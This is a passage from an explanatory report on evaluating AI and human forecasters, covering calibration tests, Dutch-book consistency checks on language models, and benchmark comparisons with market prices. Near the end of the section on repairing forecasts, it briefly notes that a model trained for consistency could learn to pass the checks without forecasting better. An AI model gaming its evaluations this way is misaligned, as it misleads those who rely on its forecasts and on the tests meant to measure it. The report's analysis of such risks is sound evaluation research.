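Checking more patterns doesn't solve the problem either. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that, whatever the data, a forecaster can eventually be calibrated on every subset of questions that a computer program can pick out from past outcomes, such as the days after two dry ones. Foster and Vohra explain that this guarantees only that the forecasts will, at some distant point, agree with the outcomes up to then, not that they will agree with later ones.

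### Tests that are harder to game

One way around Sandroni's theorem is to let the test fail some forecasters who know the truth. *Mostly calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2015) presents such a test based on calibration, following an earlier one by Colin Stewart based on likelihoods. An ignorant forecaster can't manipulate it, and it fails an informed forecaster only if the true probabilities belong to a "category I" set, which is small in a topological sense. But such a set can still contain almost every case as measured by probability. An expert who fails could therefore reasonably claim that the true probabilities were in the exceptional set, and the evaluator would find that hard to refute.

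Comparing forecasters avoids this dispute. Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score, because bookkeeping can remove the calibration part of the score but can't reduce the whole score to zero. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so the forecasters must answer the same ones.

Suppose an informed forecaster gives the true probabilities, and an uninformed one neither knows them nor sees the informed one's forecasts. If the uninformed forecaster bets at the informed one's prices, staking according to its own probabilities, Ville's inequality gives it at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying its capital by 20, so it will rarely seem much better. It can avoid falling behind only by giving nearly the same forecasts. If it gives 70% on every question when the truth is 90% on topic A and 50% on topic B, betting against it would typically multiply the informed forecaster's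 capital by about 26,000 over 100 questions.

The ignorant forecaster must not see its rival's forecasts before making its own, or it could copy them. The comparison also has limited meaning, because one forecaster will come out ahead even if neither knows anything.

Computing power limits manipulation less than one might expect, because the smooth tests that evaluators are most likely to use on yes-or-no questions take little computation to pass. The strategies in the minimax proofs can be enormous, however, and even better methods need a lot of computation when a question has many possible outcomes. For an election with ten candidates, a grid of forecasts in steps of about 10 percentage points has on the order of a billion combinations, by Mannor and Stoltz's estimate of how grids grow.

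*On Sequences with Non-Learnable Subsequences* (2008) describes a program that uses random numbers to generate a harder sequence. With probability close to one, a broad class of computable forecasters, including randomised ones, are all miscalibrated on a particular subsequence of it. This is consistent with Foster and Vohra's result, which covers the record as a whole within a small tolerance. The 2008 result is of little practical use to an evaluator, because real questions don't come from a program designed to defeat forecasters.

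### Feedback and advance notice

The results differ in what the forecaster must learn before it answers.

| Result | Outcomes it needs | What it must know about the test | If the event can react to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid's theorem | All earlier ones | Nothing | Holds only by the forecaster's own beliefs |
| Randomised calibration | All earlier ones | Which forecast values the evaluator will check | Fails if the random draw leaks |
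| Defensive forecasting | Those that the bettor uses | The bettor's rule for the current question | Holds for continuous rules |
| Logical induction | Each answer before the next similar claim, for the average error to converge | Nothing beyond the list of all fast traders | Holds for continuous traders |
| Sandroni's theorem | All earlier ones | The whole test | Fails if the random draw leaks |

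A defensive forecaster doesn't need to know the bettor's full strategy at the start. *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a proof by Takemura that the method still works if the bettor reveals its rule one question at a time. Foster and Vohra argue that keeping a test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can treat it as a random choice among known tests. That works if the forecaster knows which tests are possible and how likely each one is, but not against a bettor who uses data the forecaster has never seen.

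Withholding feedback is more effective. Suppose a forecaster must answer 1,000 questions before learning any of the outcomes, and has no information about whether 900 or 100 of the events will happen. The average of its forecasts, randomised or not, will be at least 40 percentage points off in one of the two cases. To be calibrated in both, it needs some information about the questions, if only how often similar events have happened before. Good calibration on such a batch is therefore better evidence of knowledge than the same result from a forecaster that could correct itself after each answer.

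People's long-range forecasts suggest how much feedback matters. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year predictions made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to favourable scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. They had little chance to correct themselves because each answer took ten years to arrive, and an AI forecaster asked about 2040 has the same problem.

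When forecasters get feedback along the way, an evaluator can check whether their current errors balance past ones. Foster and Hart suggest this check even for well-calibrated human forecasters. They claim only that calibration on yes-or-no questions is so easy to achieve that it shouldn't surprise anyone, not that these people balance their errors deliberately.

Withholding feedback, though, means that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can fail a test on a batch of questions if the outcomes depend on one another. If one election decides all 1,000 questions, an honest forecast of 50% on each will be off by 50 percentage points no matter which side wins.

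## Contradictory forecasts and sure profits

Almost all the tests so far compare forecasts with outcomes, so they can reveal little about a forecast for 2040 until 2040. But an evaluator can check today whether a forecaster's answers to related questions contradict one another. If they do, the forecaster is exploitable by contradiction, and a bettor can profit whatever happens.

### The Dutch book argument

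The first section gave an example of a Dutch book. A forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing this year and a 50% chance of not passing, so a bettor who sells the forecaster a contract on each event keeps 0.10 whether or not the bill passes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet in a Dutch book is fair by the agent's own probabilities, but together the bets guarantee the agent a loss. Philosophers take this to show that the probabilities are irrational. The argument assumes that people's probabilities are the prices at which they would bet, which some might dispute. A language model usually doesn't bet, so the profit someone could make by betting against its forecasts is just a measure of how badly they conflict.

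The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a bettor can guarantee a profit, or make a Dutch book, exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. If such a distribution exists, every bet has an expected gain of zero under it, so no combination of bets can win in every case. The proof of the converse treats the forecasts as a point. For example, forecasts of 0.6 for an event and 0.5 for its opposite form the point (0.6, 0.5). The possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the consistent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. With more questions, the consistent forecasts form a solid shape with flat sides. If a set of forecasts is outside this shape, a flat surface separates it from the shape, and the direction at right angles to that surface gives the bettor's stakes.

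In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate AI systems. The measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake, which linear programming can find quickly. In the example, the bettor guarantees 0.10 on two contracts, so the measure is 0.05. If the measure is zero, no other test of the same forecasts can find a contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, show that the measure also equals the size of the smallest correction that would make the forecasts consistent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single forecast. Changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% moves each forecast by 5 points, and no smaller correction would make them consistent. At least one of the two forecasts must therefore be wrong by 5 points or more, but the contradiction doesn't show which one.

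### Judging forecasts without knowing the answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for tasks where nobody can tell whether an answer is right, because the AI system is better than its judges or the truth isn't available. A person who can't beat a chess engine can still notice that it gives opposing evaluations of two equivalent positions. In forecasting, they found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted worse sports records for later dates than for earlier ones, although a record for the fastest time, for example, can't get slower.

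The same reasoning applies to questions that will resolve decades from now or never. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and turned them into 3,000 checks that an evaluator could score immediately.

### Running the checks on a language model

Paleka and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Collect questions from forecasting websites, or have a language model write them from news articles or a list of topics.
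2. Have a model combine them into logically related groups. A second model call scores how sensible each combination is, and a third rejects groups whose logic is wrong.
3. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
4. Compute the profit that a bettor could guarantee from the answers.

They used ten kinds of check, including these six:

| Check | Questions | What the forecasts must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
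| Negation | A; not A | They add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | They are equal |
| Consequence | A; something that must happen if A does | A is no more likely than its consequence |
| Conjunction | A; B; both | "Both" is no more likely than A or B alone, and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Conditional | A; B if A happens; both | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(both) |
| Expected evidence | A; B; A if B happens; A if B doesn't | P(A) is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of B |

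To calculate the profit, Paleka and colleagues treat the forecasts as the opening prices of an automated market maker. A bettor who moves the price of an event from P to r gains ln(r/P) if the event happens and ln((1 − r)/(1 − P)) if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the new prices that make the worst-case total as large as possible. For an event forecast at a and its negation at b, the result is

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

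For the bill, the bettor moves the prices to about 55% and 45% and gains 0.0102, much less than 0.10 because the prices move against the bettor during the trade. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the forecasts for the bill only just fail. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but the profit is 0.057. Like the logarithmic score, this profit measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

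The models in the study are now old. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting websites. The study's more lasting contribution was to compare consistency with accuracy. The table shows the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

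| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well, but the combined figures are less impressive than they look, because better models tend to be better at most tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so an evaluator who used the exam to guess which model forecasts best would have done only somewhat worse than one who used the combined figures. A second measure of inconsistency, based on statistical noise instead of profit, had higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures come from a small set of forecasters and exclude any that did worse than always answering 50%.

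### Newer models still contradict themselves

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the next day's return for a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, and asked about each event in a separate session. In one case a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. A bettor who bought a third of a contract on each of the first two events and sold a third of a contract on the combined event would gain 0.011 for certain.

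The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The smallest sufficient correction therefore averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the first model and 20 for the second. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216 across all 15 models. Ranking the models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores.

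Consistency also depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. GPT-OSS-120B contradicted itself significantly more when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. The increases were largest when the user mentioned feeling "really optimistic" or having a gut feeling of 70%. Asking for each forecast five times and averaging barely helped, because 95% of the answers were the same every time. The model was also less consistent when forecasting for single days two, five and ten years ahead, with average profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

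When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once, the contradictions almost vanished. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports much the same result for three models tested on 30 groups of questions about politics, technology and other current affairs. When the models answered the questions in separate chats, more than half the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered each group within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

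Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that lasts from one chat to the next. The models may instead just be adjusting the numbers to fit. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) warns that asking about all the options together hides inconsistency, because a model can make its answers add up by simple arithmetic. Asking in separate sessions is a harder test and closer to ordinary use, where related questions usually come from different people.

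The result also depends on how an evaluator obtains a probability from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a negation error of 0.122 when Qwen3.8-27B stated its probability, but 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from the model's internal probabilities for the first word of its answer. A model called Jev, which outputs probabilities directly, had an error of 0.064.

A system can also contradict itself even if each of its parts is consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that asked four specialist agents about the largest IPO by an American AI start-up in 2026. Each agent estimated the chance that the company would come from its own sector. The sectors covered every possibility without overlapping, but the four probabilities added up to 250%. No agent had made a detectable error, because none was given the other three questions.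 Kotawala proves that consistent parts are guaranteed to form a consistent whole only if no logical relation links questions given to different parts.

### Calibrated but contradictory

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still lose money to a Dutch book on every question. Suppose it makes two forecasts for each of 200 bills:

| Bills | Number that pass | Forecast for "passes" | Forecast for "does not pass" | Bettor's trade | Sure profit per bill |
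|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tax bills | 60 | 60% | 50% | Sells both contracts | 0.10 |
| 100 health bills | 40 | 40% | 50% | Buys both contracts | 0.10 |

Events given 60% happen 60% of the time, and those given 40% happen 40% of the time. The forecaster also gives 50% to 200 events, and 100 of them happen, since 40 tax bills pass and 60 health bills fail. The forecaster is calibrated at every level, yet a bettor who knows nothing about bills makes a total profit of 20. An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would have to check each topic separately to find the error.

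Improving calibration therefore needn't remove contradictions. Matta, Naphade and Zou tested this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), using factual questions that take two steps to answer. Once a model has the answer to the first step, it should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was less confident 31% of the time. Common methods that reduced calibration error did not change how often these contradictions occurred. Matta and colleagues measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, so some of the contradictions may be noise.

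When the same model stated its confidence in words, only 4.9% of the questions showed a reversal. It gave almost every answer, right or wrong, a confidence close to 100%, and confidences that are all so high rarely contradict one another, so the low rate was not an improvement.

### Consistent but wrong

Consistency guarantees little. In an extreme example from Andrews and Sarkar, a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

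Removing a contradiction improves the forecasts slightly. If the forecaster lowers its probability that the bill passes from 60% to 55%, and its probability that the bill fails from 50% to 45%, the sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the bill passes and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. The average Brier score falls by 0.0025 in either case. But if the bill has a 5% chance of passing, the expected score only falls from 0.30 to 0.2975, which is still worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

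Kotawala proves more generally that moving a group of forecasts to the nearest consistent set lowers their total expected squared error by at least the square of the distance moved, provided that the real probabilities obey the assumed logic. The correction can increase the error if someone has recorded an outcome wrongly or if two questions aren't quite opposites. On "A or B" questions, Kotawala found only a borderline improvement of 0.0027 in the Brier score, and attributes the weak result to a few groups whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed logic.

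Paleka and colleagues tested whether repairing contradictory forecasts makes a forecaster more accurate. Their system generated a question related to the original, had GPT-4o mini forecast both, and answered with the price to which the bettor would move the original question. It could then repeat the process on its own corrected forecasts. The table shows the results after four rounds on questions from news articles.

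| Repair | Guaranteed profit on the repaired check | Average profit over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The negation repair removed most of the contradictions it was aimed at, but made the forecaster less accurate and less consistent overall. On the conditional check, the guaranteed profit more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. The other two repairs improved the Brier score slightly, but Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains in accuracy are not reliable.

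This doesn't conflict with Kotawala's proof, which covers the question and its negation together. The Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions. If the model's forecasts for negated questions are worse, combining the two will improve the forecasts for the negated questions and worsen those for the original ones. For the bill, the repair lowers the forecast that it passes from 60% to 55%, which is less accurate if it does pass.

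Training on outcomes may work better than repairing forecasts afterwards. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on the results of past questions also reduced contradictions, although it didn't target them. Training directly for consistency is riskier, because a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting better. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second AI system search for new checks that the forecaster is likely to fail.

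## AI forecasters measured against outcomes and market prices

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong, so anyone choosing an AI forecaster also needs to see how its past forecasts turned out. By late 2026 the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Market prices are a harder test, and about three quarters of the ranked entries in one leading public contest scored no better on market questions than they would have by copying the market price given in their instructions.

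### Level with the best human forecasters

Each round of the ForecastBench contest has 500 questions. A program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from sources such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half, the "market questions", come from four forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and one run by the research organisation RAND.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-values for a difference in accuracy were 0.41 for the leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry, and 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The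 institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events. Dataset questions favour language models, which are good at looking up figures and base rates.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, especially when one of them has a short record. The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026.

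In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is two years old. It also objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although forecasters do better in teams, and that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, look much like dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already listed the old baseline as a caveat and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The teamwork objection is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because a median of 39 forecasts already pools the forecasters' knowledge, though without discussion.

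Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. According to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

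Only the best bots reached parity with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds such systems.

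### What a copier would score

ForecastBench's tournament includes the latest market price with each market question, or the crowd's forecast if the platform has no trading. A system can therefore score well without doing any forecasting. Good Judgment noted that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by copying the price. The calculation follows ForecastBench's own scoring code:

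1. For each question, take the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. This measures how hard the question was.
2. Subtract it from the forecaster's squared error and average the differences. The result is the adjusted score, which is negative if the forecaster was more accurate than the market.
3. Add the market's average squared error over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026.
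4. Take the square root, subtract it from 1 and multiply by 100. This is the published index, on which higher is better.

A forecaster that submitted the due-date price would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769), or 72.3. But the price in the prompt is ten days older, and its average squared error is 0.0076 higher. Copying that price would give an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845), or 70.9, which Dominus treats as the score of a forecaster that adds nothing.

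| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copier of the price in the prompt | 0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, with the price | 0.025 | 68.1 |
| The same models, without the price | 0.158 | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | 0.173 | 50.0 |

The baseline models gained about 16 points when they saw the market price, but they would have scored higher by repeating it. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.9 or lower.

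Dominus also tested whether luck could explain the difference in accuracy between the market price and 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is needed because some entries will look good by luck. About 90 of the 527 were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them were actually better either, chance alone would make about two look significantly better. Two entries did look significantly better, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). With 527 tests, an entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to remain significant after correction. Even counting only those 90, the threshold would be about 0.0006.

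Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi deserve a test without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the contest's human reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention by leading the same leaderboard.

The figure of 442 is also a little harsh on the forecasters. Dominus says the comparison is with the price they saw, but the adjusted scores use the newer due-date price. A forecaster that exactly copied the price in its prompt would fall short by 0.0076 on average, and over enough questions it could be counted among the 442.

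A forecast that closely matches the market price doesn't prove that the system copied it. In one of the top 30 entries, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often agree anyway. The human forecasters used the prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

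The index can also change even if the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the market's average error over the pool of questions rose by 37%. Comparing a new system's August index with the superforecasters' April index would have overstated the humans' lead.

### Three scores for the same models

Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on Kalshi contracts, reports Brier score, calibration error and market return for the same forecasts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. Every model received the same news and market prices, so the results reflect how well each model used information but not how well it searched for it. The paper measured market return by simulating a $1 bet on each contract, on whichever side ("yes" or "no") was better value according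 to the model's forecast. The table shows five of the models, with their ranks among those five in brackets.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (2) | $0.943 (1) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (2) | 0.043 (3) | $0.864 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (3) | 0.041 (1) | $0.909 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (4) | 0.067 (5) | $0.883 (3) |
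| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (5) | 0.060 (4) | $0.805 (5) |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best calibrated of the five models, but two others had better Brier scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the worst calibrated but lost less money than Grok 4. The market price had a larger calibration error than any of the models, yet only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market. In Murphy's terms, the prices probably had better resolution than most of the models.

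Some of these differences are too small to matter. The three best calibration errors are within 0.002 of one another, and GPT-5's lead over the market on the Brier score is half the margin of error on either score. The betting loss is clearer, since GPT-5's return was $0.943, give or take $0.042.

Part of the loss comes from the betting rule, which stakes a dollar on every contract, even when the model agrees with the price, and so pays the exchange's costs each time. The same rule returned only $0.90 per dollar when applied to the market's own probabilities, which match the price by definition.

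Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event resolved, but the market became more accurate than them near the end, as traders reacted to the latest news. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts made in the last three hours. About 76% of the events were in sport, but they found similar patterns after giving other topics more weight.

### Trading on the forecasts

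Gu and colleagues tested newer models by simulating trades whose stakes grow with the gap between forecast and price. The trades used 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on Kalshi and Polymarket. The profit identity described earlier implies that a bettor's return is the sum of its advantage on the Brier score and a bonus for disagreeing with the price. The table gives both as percentages of the money spent. The letters mark different prompts, and the last column is calculated from the other figures, as explained below.

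| Model | Brier advantage | Bonus | Return | Best weight in a blend with the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9 | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7 | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | 7.3 | 16% |

GPT-5.5 was less accurate than the market under both prompts but still made a profit, although the 7.3% for the second prompt could be luck. Someone who wants good probabilities can still use such a forecast, by moving the price part of the way towards it. Let P be the price, e the forecast, y the outcome and w the weight on the forecast, so that the blend is P + w(e − P). Compared with the price alone, the blend lowers the squared error by

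w × 2(e − P)(y − P) − w² × (e − P)².

The term 2(e − P)(y − P) equals a bettor's profit from trading 2(e − P) contracts. If that profit is positive on average, then averaging the forecast with the price, with a small enough weight on the forecast, must improve on the price alone. The best weight is the average profit divided by twice the average bonus, which for GPT-5.5 (B) is 16.8/64.4, or about 26%. This ignores trading costs, and someone choosing the weight in advance would have to estimate it from earlier questions.

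Alur and colleagues found the same effect with Bridgewater's system. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two was more accurate than using the consensus alone. A system that scores worse than one that copies the market price may therefore still be worth consulting alongside that price.

Returns in Gu and colleagues' simulation depended heavily on the size of the stakes. With Kelly stakes, four of the five models in the table would have lost everything, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have made more than 1,200%. The results also have a selection problem like the one on ForecastBench, because these five were among the best performers and most of the models tested lost money. The simulation assumed that the trades didn't move prices, which is less plausible for large sums.

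To test the strategy in real trading, the researchers gave Gemini 3 a Kalshi account with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it reviewed the open markets, except those with ambiguous rules and those of types that language models tend to forecast badly. It traded in 129 markets and ended with $360.67, a gain of 80% after $26.31 in fees. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

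One account over 26 days is a very small test, as the researchers acknowledge, and $200 is too little to show how the strategy would work for a fund. The agent also kept adjusting its positions as prices changed, so it could profit by predicting the next price even if its probabilities for the final outcomes were inaccurate. One author works for Kalshi's research arm.

### Subsets where good forecasters do badly

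Alexander writes that human and AI forecasters are both weak at predicting AI progress. As an example, Alexander cites a forecast from the summer of 2026 that proved too low, in which top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year.

If forecasters give an event a 5% chance and it happens, that alone is weak evidence against them. A bettor who had given it 50% would have multiplied their money by ten, less than the twentyfold gain that the earlier tests required. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck. These errors are not fully independent, because one unexpected speed-up can affect many questions at once. Some experts also doubt that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast.

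Another weakness is conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea of a condition. The experts Alexander interviewed expect gradual improvement, but think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters.

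Someone choosing a policy usually wants to know what it would cause, which is even harder to forecast. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, a forecaster can correctly link their victory to a bad economy even if their winning did the economy no harm. History shows only the outcome of the choice that was made, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. How well the results apply to real policies is uncertain.

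Crowds are also weaker on some subjects. *The knowability of the future* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, October 2026) studied about a million contracts across 12 subject areas and found that prices were well calibrated even when the outcome was still far off. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. According to Avi Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), a Hebrew article for the science site Hayadan, the markets gave probabilities that were too high in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low in elections.

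An AI forecaster that relies on prices may inherit these errors, and correcting them by broad topic could make some forecasts worse. For example, if technology forecasts are too high on average, lowering them all would also lower forecasts about AI progress, which have tended to be too low. As with the distant-deadline questions within topic A, the average for the larger group hides the errors in a subset.

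A model's strong topics may also change from one version to the next. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six older models about 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without giving them prices or letting them search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had similar overall Brier scores, between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast at the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The scores by topic varied much more:

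| Topic | Questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102 | 0.229 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.179 | 0.219 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123 | 0.129 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.205 | 0.208 |

Geopolitics was the best topic for Opus 4.1 and the worst for the newer Opus 4.6. Some of that change could be luck, since there were only 34 questions. The topics also have different base rates, so a lower score on weather than on sports doesn't necessarily show more skill. Still, a buyer who chose a system for its geopolitics record would have good reason to test the next version.

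Gu and colleagues found that for some models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, the further a forecast was from the market price, the less often it was on the right side of that price. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus showed no such decline, and stayed within 15 points of the price on about nine forecasts in ten. Their accuracy was almost the same as the market's, and they made a profit in the simulation. A user who sees a model give 70% when the price is 30% should therefore check how that model's large disagreements with the market have turned out in the past.

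### How fair a standard the market price is

A price is most useful as a benchmark when many people have money at stake, which isn't true of every "market" question. Of ForecastBench's four sources of these questions, only Polymarket uses real money. Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus and RAND's platform collect forecasts without trading.

Election markets provide some of the best evidence for trusting prices. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi's prices before the 2024 US elections with forecasts from statistical models based on polls. Kalshi was more accurate on the presidential race nationally, in all seven battleground states and across 19 Senate races. Anyone who used one of the models to bet against Kalshi would have lost money in every group of presidential contests.

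The result for the national race rests on a single outcome. Four market-based forecasters, including Kalshi, had average Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, equivalent to giving Donald Trump, who won, a chance of about 57–59%. The poll-based models scored 0.241 to 0.252, equivalent to a chance of about 50%. If Kamala Harris had won, the markets would have scored about 0.33 to 0.35, worse than the poll-based models. The state and Senate races add less evidence than the same number of independent races would, because a national polling error would affect many of them in the same direction.

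Kalshi did worse on 24 contests for the House of Representatives. It opened those markets only six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. The polling website FiveThirtyEight forecast these races better, with a Brier score of 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241, and a bettor who followed its model would have made a profit. But the markets averaged only about $10,000 each, so there was little money to be made. Beating a thinly traded price may take little skill, and the price may stay wrong because few people find it worth correcting.

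Limits on trading could have a similar effect. PredictIt caps each trader's stake in a contract at $850, and its score of 0.219 on the 2024 presidential race fell between those of the other markets and the poll-based models. Traders don't have to resemble the electorate. On Kalshi, 86% of traders were men and half were under 30, but Crane and Strumpf found no sign that prices favoured the candidate these traders preferred. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and how they bet was unrelated to the politics of where they lived.

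Even in busy markets, trading costs leave small errors uncorrected. In the Gemini 3 pilot, fees alone came to about one cent per contract, or one percentage point. An error of that size hardly matters for a contract at 50 cents, but for a disaster priced at 1% it could be the difference between a real risk and almost none.

Some researchers doubt prediction-market prices on disease outbreaks altogether, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 19% chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price later fell to 5%. The fall might have corrected an overreaction to alarming news or been a sensible response to reassuring news, and the price alone can't show which.

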